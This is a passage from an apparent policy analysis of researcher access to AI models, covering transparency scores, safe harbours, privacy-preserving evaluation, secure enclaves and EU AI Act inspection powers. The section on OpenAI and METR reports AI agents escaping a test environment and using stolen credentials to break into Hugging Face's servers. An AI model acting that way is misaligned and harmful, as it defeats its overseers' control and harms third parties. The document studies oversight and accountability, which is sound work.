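The risk varies widely between companies. The researchers detected no changes at OpenAI, although its 19 endpoints would have changed about six times at the average rate. All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models that companies were hosting for customers. A researcher can avoid this problem by downloading the weights and running the model privately, but must then buy or rent the hardware.

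The test can't distinguish a retrained model from new hardware or software, and only the companies could have said which had changed. Chauvin and colleagues asked some of them. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details.

The method also works only where a company reports probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, 23% of the endpoints that responded reported them. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring users to request at least 16 output tokens at a time from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. The change made this kind of monitoring more expensive on OpenRouter, though there is no sign that OpenAI meant to obstruct researchers.

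Companies also retire models. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep access to models after newer versions replace them, so that others can repeat a test. Without that access, a researcher who gets a different result on the new version can't tell whether the earlier study was wrong or the product has changed.

### Secrecy, and the rules for researchers

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on 100 questions about what they disclose. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), appeared in December 2025 and covered 13 companies. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

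Part of the fall may come from harder questions, since the team rewrote the list and raised the standard for several items. But some companies also stopped publishing information they had given before. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025.

Companies disclosed least about training data, the computing power used in training, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. Researchers would need information on the last two to study delusions among chatbot users. Most companies published tests of their models' abilities and risks, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

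IBM's score is strong evidence that an AI developer can disclose this much. But IBM sells mainly to businesses, and such companies scored consistently higher. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score, 2024 to 2025 | Down 14 points | Down 5 points | Down 6 points |
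| Who prepared the 2025 report | OpenAI | The Index team | Google |
| Example of dealings with outside testers | Told METR that its findings did not contradict internal results | Gave testers about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 | Often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors |

*Frontier AI Auditing* gives the example for Google. If nobody knows who tested a model, nobody can ask the testers what access they had or whether the company paid them.

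The scores are a year old, and newer models have since replaced the ones assessed. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5.

Several questions in the Index concern the rules for outside researchers. They cover whether a company explains how it grants API credits, whether it offers anyone specialised access, how outsiders should report a flaw, how it enforces its usage policy, and what its policy is on legal action against people who test its models in good faith.

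Anthropic's disclosures were adequate on every item where OpenAI's were, except for bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find flaws) and the retention of users' data. Its rules on credits, specialised access and legal action were therefore at least as well documented as OpenAI's. But a company can document strict rules well, for example by explaining clearly that it will close the accounts of people who break its usage policy, while making no exception for research.

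Account closure is a particular worry for safety researchers. Testing whether a chatbot will help with a crime requires sending messages much like those of someone who wants that help, and an automated monitor may not be able to tell the two apart. The Index's question about good-faith research mentions legal action but not the loss of an account, so a company could promise never to sue and still end a project by suspending the researcher's account.

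Invited evaluators also have less freedom to publish than paying customers. Charnock and colleagues recommend confidentiality agreements and the removal of sensitive details to make deeper access safe. These precautions are reasonable for dangerous biological information, for example, but they also let a company influence what the public learns unless someone else decides what counts as sensitive.

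### OpenAI and METR

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its "diverse engagement with external testing". The same month, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit, to investigate.

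According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers worked for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved in the break-in, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. No other outside body investigated. METR learned enough to publish a detailed report in late August. But Michael Wagner described Meta's 2020 election studies as "independence by permission", and the phrase fits this arrangement too.

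On 9 October OpenAI said that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", but it did not give details of the violations. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

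The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but was given no further details. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers say he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

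Both sides could be partly right. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something that company policy forbids, and a company can enforce a genuine policy more strictly against people who cause it trouble. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were justified without knowing what the three shared. The only public evidence directly linking any of the dismissals to METR is Korbak's account of his own.

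The researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. They also urged the company to keep its promise to let third-party safety monitors work inside it. If the researchers are right about the effect on staff, those monitors could learn less even with every formal permission, because an evaluator with six days and seven questions relies heavily on employees to explain where to look.

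## The arguments for a legal duty to admit researchers, and the objections

METR could investigate OpenAI's escaped agents only because OpenAI invited it. Supporters of a legal duty want researchers to have access without an invitation. They usually offer several arguments together, but some of these justify only a milder remedy.

### Five arguments for a duty

A company that controls researchers' access decides which studies take place. It has little reason to admit a study that might embarrass it, even though the public may need that study most. So someone other than the company should choose the researchers. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) apply this argument to AI companies' access programmes in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants, and that people without contacts might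 never get a reply.

This evidence is thin because it comes from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues. They also concede that the companies may have had too few staff to handle applications. Social Science One provides better evidence, since its first call for proposals openly excluded studies of Facebook's internal decisions. Companies do sometimes investigate awkward questions about themselves, as OpenAI did when it counted users with signs of psychosis. But nobody outside OpenAI could make it investigate obvious follow-up questions, such as whether a particular update had raised the number.

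Even if the argument is sound, it supports independent selection of researchers, which doesn't necessarily require a law. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let universities or NAIRR, an American programme that shares AI resources with researchers, decide who gets access. They admit that this would work badly if companies picked only a few partners or left out their critics. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends that policymakers create an independently mediated programme, which would take the choice of partners away from the companies.

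A second argument is that AI developers choose and pay their own auditors, and an auditor who wants more work from a client tends to judge in the client's favour. These audits therefore can't be the only outside check. Hartmann and colleagues take the claim about auditors' bias from an opinion paper on financial auditing. Their example of Wirecard supports the need for other outside checks, but not for a legal right of access, because the journalists who exposed the fraud had no legal right to the company's records. A government could also remove the auditors' dependence more directly, by charging developers a fee and assigning the auditors itself.

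Researchers' freedom to invent their own tests is a better reason to admit them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) cites the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's cars detected the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and their emission controls worked less well the rest of the time. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is under way and controls the system throughout. The developer would find it harder to prepare for a test it couldn't predict.

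A legal duty could also help regulators, who have limited staff and can't look for every harm. They can use published research to decide where to look, so a law that helps researchers gather evidence should improve enforcement. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. That work covered security-critical subjects and not, for instance, how chatbots affect lonely people. A shortage of staff is first of all a reason to hire more, so the argument is more convincing where officials don't yet know that a harm exists, or would prefer not to find it.

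Longpre et al. and Hartmann et al. both argue that outsiders bring knowledge that companies lack. No developer employs people who understand every language, profession and community in which its product is used, and harms often depend on details specific to them. More outside researchers should therefore find more harms. For example, outsiders have found weaknesses in how models handle languages with little available text, and Bloomberg reporters found biases in the image generator Stable Diffusion by using it to produce 5,100 pictures of people.

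But those outsiders needed only what the public could already use. Their successes are a reason to protect testers and to welcome many kinds of them. A duty to share data matters when experts need records to apply their knowledge. A psychiatrist, for example, might recognise the first signs of a delusion that OpenAI's detector misses, but only by reading the conversations. The law could also exclude people with useful expertise by defining researchers narrowly. Hartmann and colleagues want people affected by AI systems to take part in audits, and many of those people don't belong to a research organisation.

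The remaining argument for a duty is that companies can withdraw voluntary access. Some studies take years, and researchers who fear losing access will avoid questions that might provoke the company. Only a legal duty can let them begin long or unwelcome studies without that fear. Bucknall and colleagues observe that evaluators have little bargaining power as long as a developer can walk away.

Facebook and Twitter have shown how quickly a company can cut researchers off. Longpre and colleagues think AI developers have even more control, because people need accounts to use the leading models and the models' replies aren't publicly visible. By March 2024 they knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so readers can't judge those cases. In the case they do describe,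 Midjourney repeatedly suspended one of the co-authors, the artist Reid Southen, who had shown that its image generator reproduced copyrighted work.

This is the most persuasive of the five arguments. Companies have already done what it describes, and neither independent selection nor better auditors would stop them from doing it again. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post, raises a newer worry that AI companies' employees will have increasingly better models than outside safety researchers can use. A right to study a model would not fully solve this, because those researchers also want to use the model in other work.

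### Theft, misuse and trade secrets

One of the best arguments against a badly designed duty comes from Bucknall and colleagues, who favour outside evaluation. They warn that an "ill-formed regulatory requirement" could reverse the present imbalance of power and significantly compromise the security of models. A developer free to refuse access can turn away a team with poor security. Under a duty, a regulator would make that decision, and might know less about the threat.

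The risk of a leak grows with the number of approved teams. If each team had a 1% chance per year of leaking a model's weights (an invented figure), and these risks were independent, then with 50 teams the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 40%. Nobody could get the weights back once criminals had copied them.

Hurel and colleagues provide the most detailed account of these risks, written for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. They consulted 39 experts, some from AI companies. Besides theft of the model, they list reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering, bypassing of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that continues after it should have ended. They recommend controls suited to each risk, such as time limits and giving evaluators only the access they need. Although Google funded the study, they do not conclude that companies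 should keep outsiders away.

The main reply is structured access, in which researchers use a model through an interface while the weights stay on the company's computers. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, propose giving researchers the minimum access their work requires.

An interface can still leak information. Charnock and colleagues explain that a skilled user can work out parts of a model's design from the probabilities it gives to possible next words. A dishonest evaluator with access to a version that never refuses requests could also use it to help plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues recommend temporary accounts and records of every operation, which would make misuse easier to detect. But Reuel and colleagues list how different kinds of access affect theft and misuse among the field's open questions, so it would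 be rash to promise that remote white-box access is safe. A right to conversation logs carries much less of this risk, because the logs contain no weights.

Trade secrets are a separate concern, since a rival could profit from a good idea without stealing a model. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a company 16 months behind the leader would need four times as much computing power to match its performance. Evaluators who work for several developers might also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

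Confidentiality agreements can address much of the concern about trade secrets, and many studies of harm don't require access to them at all. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a trade secret. Bucknall and colleagues note that developers may also keep training data private to protect themselves from copyright claims or to hide improper handling of data. If the law let companies decide, they could withhold data for those reasons too. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, a regulator decides, and the same arrangement could work for AI developers.

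### Studying private data without seeing it

Users' privacy is the hardest objection to giving researchers a right to conversation logs. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and most have never agreed to let a university read what they wrote. Removing names may not help when other details identify the person.

Privacy-enhancing technologies offer a partial answer, because they let researchers put questions to data they cannot see. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe two trials of software from OpenMined, an American non-profit. In 2023 outside researchers used it to study the French video platform Dailymotion:

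1. Dailymotion put its data on a secure server. The data linked each video's title and tags to how strongly the algorithm recommended it.
2. Dailymotion gave the researchers invented data in the same format, which they used to write and test their code.
3. The researchers submitted the code and explained their question, which was whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos.
4. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the code run on the real data.
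5. The researchers received the answer, which was that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

The trial showed that a company and outsiders could complete a study this way without a long legal review. But it concerned videos, which are much less sensitive than private conversations. Dailymotion also supplied the data and could have rejected the question.

An answer can reveal something private, for example if a researcher asks how many users in one small village have mentioned suicide. Differential privacy, another technique that Beers and Toner list, reduces this risk by adding random noise to results. In a common version for counting people, the average size of the noise is 1/ε, where a smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. If ε is 0.1, the count will be wrong by 10 people on average. That barely matters for a count of 700 users in a million, but it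 makes a count of 7 in a small town useless. Repeated questions about the same people weaken the protection, so the operator must limit them.

Some research also requires reading conversations, not just counting them. A psychiatrist, for example, has to follow a conversation to understand how a delusion developed. Approved researchers would need supervised remote access to the logs, through the kind of secure processing environment that a coordinator can require under Article 40. This would still intrude on users' privacy, but far less than sending the logs to a university. OpenMined's *DSA Article 40 after EDMO* argues that Article 40 already allows researchers to send their code to a platform's data. It also warns that a secure system is of little use if it contains the wrong data or lacks documentation.

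### Keeping the model and the test secret

Evaluators sometimes have secrets too. If a developer sees their test questions, the questions may end up in its training data, and the model will then score well without having improved. Secure enclaves can protect both sides. An enclave is a protected part of a computer whose hardware encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how two organisations can use one:

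1. One organisation starts the enclave, usually on a rented cloud computer. It can switch the enclave off but gets no other special power.
2. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of the software that is running. Both organisations compare this with the fingerprint of the software they agreed to use. Most of that software is public, so either of them can rebuild it to check.
3. The developer uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its questions. Neither can see the other's material.
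4. Both approve the code, which then puts the questions to the model. If one side needs to hide part of its code, the software restricts that part to a list of basic operations that cannot send data out.
5. The evaluator receives the results, and the enclave shuts down.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an early version that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute tried in 2024. They used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows from a public set of biology questions. The session took 28 minutes. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and the participants spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

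That trial was a useful rehearsal, but neither side was protecting a secret, because the evaluators could see the model's architecture and Anthropic could see the evaluation code. Beers and Toner wrote afterwards that the fundamental research problems of scaling up had been solved and that engineering remained. But according to the trial's own report, researchers still had to deal with the possibility that large groups of chips would leak information about a model through the timing of their communications.

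Google went further in August 2026 by allowing outside evaluators to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model whose weights are secret. The American evaluator AVERI used unpublished questions from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say this approach means no longer having to choose between showing the developer the questions and giving the evaluator the weights. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that the 2024 trial had not protected any real secrets.

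The Gemini trial largely answers the claim that a developer can't let outsiders test a secret model without risking either the model or the test, but some gaps remain. Deliberately breaking an enclave's protection would normally require the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer to work together. In this trial, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators relied heavily on the chip manufacturers and on the absence of security flaws. The trial also used a machine with a single AI chip, while the largest models need many.

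The signed fingerprint identifies the software but does not by itself prove that the model in the enclave is the one customers use. Beers and Toner mention this as a problem for future systems to solve. And the evaluators received test results, which contain no information about real users.

Neither kind of trial could test what happens when a company wants to refuse, because every company took part willingly and had to approve the code. Beers and Toner conclude that companies can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing access, and that legislation should serve as a backstop when they reject important research. The first conclusion is too broad, because nobody in these trials attempted white-box studies of the largest models. The second is right, because better technology makes access safer but gives companies no new reason to grant it.

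### Costs and unreliable researchers

Providing access also takes money and time. Charnock and colleagues expect companies to need staff who can set up safeguards and supervise evaluators, and they note that long evaluations could interfere with release dates. They suggest standard procedures and a single person to coordinate each visit. They also argue that the benefits might outweigh the burdens, since companies often accept outside assessments voluntarily. But this is weak evidence about a legal duty, because a company that invites two evaluators has chosen the number, the subject and the date, while under a law it might face fifty applications.

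Legislators can limit the burden by applying the duty only to large companies. The Digital Services Act does this with its threshold of 45 million users, and GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* suggests that governments could require outside study of models "deployed at scale". Vetting would also remove applicants who don't need the material. Even with both measures, access would cost money, and somebody would have to pay the researchers. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, objects that outside audits shift responsibility onto researchers and affected communities who may lack the resources. Hartmann and colleagues accept this and call for proper funding and for outside audits to be one check among several.

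Researchers can also be wrong or biased. They may lack technical skill, or try many measures and publish only the one that shows harm. Hartmann and colleagues reply that other researchers could quickly check such a result and that civil society groups would not want to damage their own reputations. This reply is good when the data are public but much weaker for confidential logs, because a sceptic might need months to get permission to see them. A law could help by requiring researchers to register their plans in advance and keep their code where a later team can run it.

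Independence can itself make a study worse. After ARC, the evaluator now called METR, examined one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic read the final report and realised that it could have helped ARC find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about ARC's method. Bucknall and colleagues recommend giving evaluators more information about the model, so that they need less help from its developer. The opposite danger is that researchers become too friendly with the companies. Rules on disclosing funding make this easier to spot, but they don't remove other incentives, such as a young academic's hope of a job at OpenAI.

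### Open models and government testing

Researchers can download open-weight models, and governments can test closed ones, so some people may think a legal duty is unnecessary. But researchers can't find out how people use ChatGPT by studying open models. Government testing is a more serious alternative, since officials can protect secrets and may have access that no university would get.

The UK's AI Security Institute shows how well this can work. When Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, the institute was the only non-American body with access to assess its safety, according to CEPA, an American think tank. Within a week, faster than most academic teams could have managed, the institute published a warning that Mythos could break into previously secure critical infrastructure.

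But governments have their own priorities. In 2025 the US government refocused its Center for AI Standards and Innovation on national security, and CEPA reports that other governments do not want to depend on classified American assessments. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a think-tank commentary, distinguishes between access for governments, independent evaluators and cybersecurity researchers, because they want it for different purposes. Testing for dangerous abilities before release can't reveal how a product affects people over the following year. A government could study those effects too, but researchers would still depend on it to choose the question and publish the results.

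### Safe harbour as a weaker remedy

Longpre and colleagues proposed a more modest reform in 2024, asking AI companies to promise two safe harbours. Under the legal one, a company would not sue people who test its products in good faith, even if they break its terms of service. Under the technical one, it would try not to penalise their accounts, would reinstate accounts it had suspended by mistake, and would offer an appeal.

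In return, researchers would report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days. They could not intentionally look at other people's data or disrupt the service. Protection would depend on their conduct, so an artist or journalist could qualify as easily as a professor. Someone who wanted to misuse a model would gain nothing, because the promise covers only people who follow the rules.

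In 2024 Anthropic and Meta already had safe harbours for traditional security research, but the companies reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith, which offered little reassurance to their critics. OpenAI widened its policy to include academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope remained unclear.

| | Right of access | Safe harbour |
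|---|---|---|
| What researchers gain | Material that only the company holds | Protection while they test what they can already reach |
| Who can use it | People whom a regulator approves | Anyone who follows the rules |
| Main burden on the company | Preparing and protecting data or access to a model | Giving up some legal claims and reviewing suspended accounts |
| What it leaves unsolved | Lawsuits and account closures over tests outside the approved project | Missing logs, training data and model internals |

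A company's promise also can't protect anyone from criminal law. Testing whether an image generator will produce sexual images of children may be a crime, whatever the tester's motives. Longpre and colleagues think governments may have to create an exception by statute. Legislators could use the same law to make the civil protections binding, so companies could no longer withdraw them.

Neither remedy ensures that a warning reaches the people who can act on it. Many flaws affect several companies' models at once, but a researcher usually has to report them to each company separately. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws and incidents. Their forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports, and only one gave guidance on child abuse material. Many of the AI researchers consulted for the paper did not know that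 OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

Their own system, also called FLARE-AI, produces one standard report that a researcher can send to several developers and public databases. They designed it with advice from 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It should save researchers a lot of repeated work, but developers remain free to ignore the reports.

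## Access for officials, auditors and appointed evaluators, 2024 to 2026

Since 2 August 2026, a developer has risked a fine if it ignores a request from the European Commission, though it can ignore a researcher's report of a flaw. The AI Act also gives inspection powers to national authorities and certifiers. Some of these powers cover general-purpose models, and others cover AI systems, which are usually finished products. ChatGPT, for example, is an AI system built on OpenAI's models.

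| Who may look | What they can obtain | Who chooses the question | What happens to the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, by request (Article 91) | A model's documentation and other information needed to check compliance | The Commission, sometimes at the scientific panel's request | No duty to publish |
| Commission, by evaluation (Article 92) | Access to the model, including its weights | The AI Office | No duty to publish |
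| Scientific panel (Articles 68 and 90) | Information that the Commission obtains for it | The panel, within its official tasks | Alerts go to the AI Office |
| National market surveillance authorities (Article 74) | Documentation and datasets for high-risk systems, and source code as a last resort | The authority | Confidentiality rules apply |
| Public bodies that protect fundamental rights (Article 77) | Documents from the market surveillance authority, and sometimes a test | The body, within its legal mandate | Confidentiality rules apply |
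| Certifiers, or notified bodies (Annex VII) | Datasets for a high-risk system, and the trained model as a last resort | The Act, through its list of requirements | Conclusions go to the developer |

The confidentiality rules protect trade secrets and similar information. An authority could still publish a conclusion with the secrets removed, but none of the provisions in the table requires it to.

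### The Commission's powers over models

The Commission normally starts with documents. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, lets it request the documentation that developers must keep and any other information it needs to check whether they are complying. A company that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine.

If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model. *Article 92*, as reproduced by the European Commission, also allows it to do so to investigate systemic risks, as the AI Act defines them. In both cases the Office must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit.

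The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes large-scale harm to public health, but the risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. If the AI Office wanted to know whether a new OpenAI model encourages delusions, OpenAI could argue that the subject fell outside the definition because less advanced models may also be able to flatter a deluded user. That argument would be harder to make under the Digital Services Act's definition.

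Once an evaluation begins, the AI Office can examine a model in depth under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code and access to the computers that run it. It can also ask to inspect and change the system's state during a conversation, and can demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

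The developer must not impose technical limits that would materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also order the developer to switch off logs of the evaluators' activity, which makes it harder for the developer to learn the test questions and train its next model on them.

Unlike METR in its investigation at OpenAI, officials using these rules could set their own questions and deadline, and could order a developer to let them query any model the AI Act covers. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum under the Digital Services Act is 6% of turnover.

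Developers' duties began a year before these powers did. The Commission could enforce the rules by requesting information, demanding access to models or ordering recalls only from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It is unclear whether the Commission has used Article 91 or 92 since then. Neither article requires it to announce a request or an evaluation, so outsiders might not know if it had.

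### Experts who work for the Commission

Scientists can apply to carry out an evaluation. The Commission can choose experts through an open call, from a standing list, from its scientific panel or through public procurement. Successful applicants work on the Commission's question and must keep the sensitive information they receive confidential, so they act as external evaluators rather than third-party researchers.

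When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources. It must also consider any contracts the expert has had over at least the previous 12 months with the company under examination or any other AI developer.

The rule is sensible but could be awkward to apply, because the evaluators with the most experience of advanced models often gained it by working with AI companies. Apollo Research, for example, examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 by arrangement with Anthropic. If that arrangement involved a contract, the Commission would have to consider it before appointing Apollo to examine even a model from another company, such as Google. A contract does not automatically disqualify an evaluator, so the Commission can decide that expertise matters more.

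A developer may object that an expert doesn't meet the legal criteria. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves this. That high standard should prevent companies from removing an expert merely for criticising them.

### The scientific panel

The European Commission has appointed 60 experts to the scientific panel, most of them academics, for renewable two-year terms. They include Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, and Miles Brundage, who founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent auditing of advanced AI. All members have signed confidentiality declarations.

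The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the stricter rules on systemic risk. According to *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) on Springlex, a website that reproduces EU law, an alert needs the votes of at least a simple majority of the members. On a panel of 60, that means 31 votes.

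According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, an alert must give reasons and may include information that the panel gathered on its own initiative. Panel members could therefore draw on research done elsewhere, including studies based on volunteers' chat logs. The Commission may respond to an alert by requesting information or evaluating the model, but does not have to.

As in the 2023 draft, the panel must go through the Commission to get information from a developer. Springlex's *Article 15 Request for assistance of the AI Office* (2025) limits such requests to what is necessary and proportionate for one of the panel's tasks, with due regard for trade secrets. The AI Office then decides whether to send the developer a request, under the procedure in Springlex's *Article 16 Processing the request for assistance*.

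In its call for panel members, the European Commission (2025) described their role as advising and supporting the AI Office and national authorities. This role would make it hard for a member to obtain information for a study of the AI Office's failings.

The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers had lost control of models, whether people can still monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves. The Commission does not name the incidents, though OpenAI had disclosed its escaped agents in July. The Commission's account of the panel, updated on 5 November, mentions no qualified alert, but this is weak evidence that the panel has not issued one, because the Commission does not have to list alerts there.

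### National authorities and certifiers

The rules for high-risk systems involve different inspectors. For example, rejected job applicants might tell a national equality body that a company's recruitment software gives women lower scores.

The equality body can request the software's documentation from the country's market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act there. If the documents do not show whether the software discriminates, the equality body can ask for a test. The authority must then organise one within a reasonable time and closely involve the equality body.

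Of the powers in the AI Act, this one comes closest to letting an outside body use a company's material to investigate a question of its own choosing. Only public bodies have it, however. A university researcher could give the equality body a reason to act, but could not require a test or see the documents.

The European Commission's *Article 74* gives the market surveillance authority full access to the documentation and to the data the developer used to train, validate and test the system. The authority can obtain the source code only if it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the legal requirements, and only after it has exhausted other tests and checks or found them insufficient.

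Certifiers are similarly restricted and can get the access to trained models that Hartmann and colleagues noted only after exhausting all other reasonable means. The European Commission's *Annex VII* also lets them visit the developer's premises, audit the developer periodically and run their own tests if the developer's tests do not satisfy them.

The developer normally chooses its certifier and must declare that it has not made the same application to another one. This prevents the developer from applying to several at once and keeping the most favourable answer. The certifier still has an interest in pleasing its client, which is one reason not to rely on auditors alone. The certifier sends its audit reports to the developer, and Annex VII does not require anyone to publish them.

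In July 2026 the EU postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems. Those for uses such as recruitment now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Until then, authorities can ask questions about these systems, but the main rules they would check them against will not apply.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The law that postponed these requirements also changed who can inspect AI systems. Its final text, published by the Council of the European Union, did not change the Commission's powers over models in Articles 91 and 92 or the rules for the scientific panel's alerts.

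Equality bodies and similar organisations can now request a wider range of documentation under the Act, but they must do so through the market surveillance authority. *Article 77* on artificialintelligenceact.eu sets the old and new wording side by side. Previously, these bodies could request documentation on certain high-risk systems directly and only had to inform the authority. Now the authority must obtain the material from the company if necessary. The bodies can request "any information or documentation" created or maintained under the Act, and the new wording no longer limits this to high-risk systems. They also keep any power that other laws give them to approach companies directly.

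The largest change is that the AI Office now has sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for AI systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. It is also solely responsible for AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large platform or search engine. ChatGPT is in both groups because OpenAI made both the product and the model, and because ChatGPT has been designated as a very large search engine.

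For these systems, the AI Office can:

- order a company to provide access to a system and explain it;
- order it to keep data and documents needed for an investigation;
- enter its premises in the EU, copy records and question staff;
- appoint independent external experts and auditors to help.

The order to keep data could matter a great deal for a study of delusions, because a company that routinely deletes old conversations would otherwise destroy the evidence. But the investigation has to concern a breach of the AI Act, so the AI Office could not collect the conversations just because a psychiatrist thought them worth studying.

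Researchers gained a way to raise concerns, because the AI Office can act on complaints under Article 85 about the systems it supervises. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can complain. A psychologist could, for instance, argue that a chatbot unlawfully exploits the vulnerabilities of disabled users. But only companies that build on someone else's model have a formal right to complain about the model's developer. When a national authority asks the AI Office to act, the Office must say within four months whether it will, but the amendments set no such deadline for private complaints.

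The AI Office must publish its decision when it finds that a company has broken the rules or when it accepts a company's binding commitments. Each decision must name the parties and give the main content and any penalties, subject to confidentiality. The duty also seems to cover decisions to close a case without finding a breach, because they appear in the same article. The AI Act has no matching requirement for evaluations of general-purpose models, so the public could learn more from a case about ChatGPT than from one about the model inside it.

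The amendments also introduced a better way of assigning certifiers for a small group of systems. If a high-risk system supervised by the AI Office needs outside certification, the Commission is responsible for the assessment and entrusts the work to a certifier, known as a notified body. The developer pays, but the certifier acts for the Commission, so it has little need to please the developer, at least for that assessment. The group is small because most high-risk systems do not need outside certification, and many that do are products that remain under national authorities.

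Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material if they lack adequate safeguards, and has banned using a system for that purpose. The ban makes an exception where national law provides a defence. According to a recital, this includes legitimate red-teaming and evaluation to check whether a system complies, which addresses one legal risk for people who test image generators. Another recital leaves open prosecution under criminal law, so testers would still need to know whether their own country recognises the defence.

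The amendments connect the AI Act more closely with the Digital Services Act, but not on researcher access. A recital makes the Digital Services Act's risk assessments, countermeasures and annual audits the starting point for assessing AI systems in designated services, but does not mention Article 40. It also provides that authorities may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. The AI Office therefore could not pass records to the Digital Services Act's enforcers for use in a case without the company's agreement.

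### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

The most specific European promises to outside evaluators are voluntary. The AI Act requires developers of models it classes as posing systemic risk to evaluate them and reduce the risks. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* describes one way to comply, and Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out its part on safety and security. The nine were independent experts who chaired the drafting, and three of them now sit on the scientific panel.

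Companies that sign this part promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a model before its release, in addition to their own tests. The evaluators should receive enough access, information, time and computing power for the job. Where appropriate, this includes:

- the model's internal computations and its written reasoning;
- a version with the fewest safeguards, such as one that does not refuse requests;
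- relevant training data and the results of earlier tests.

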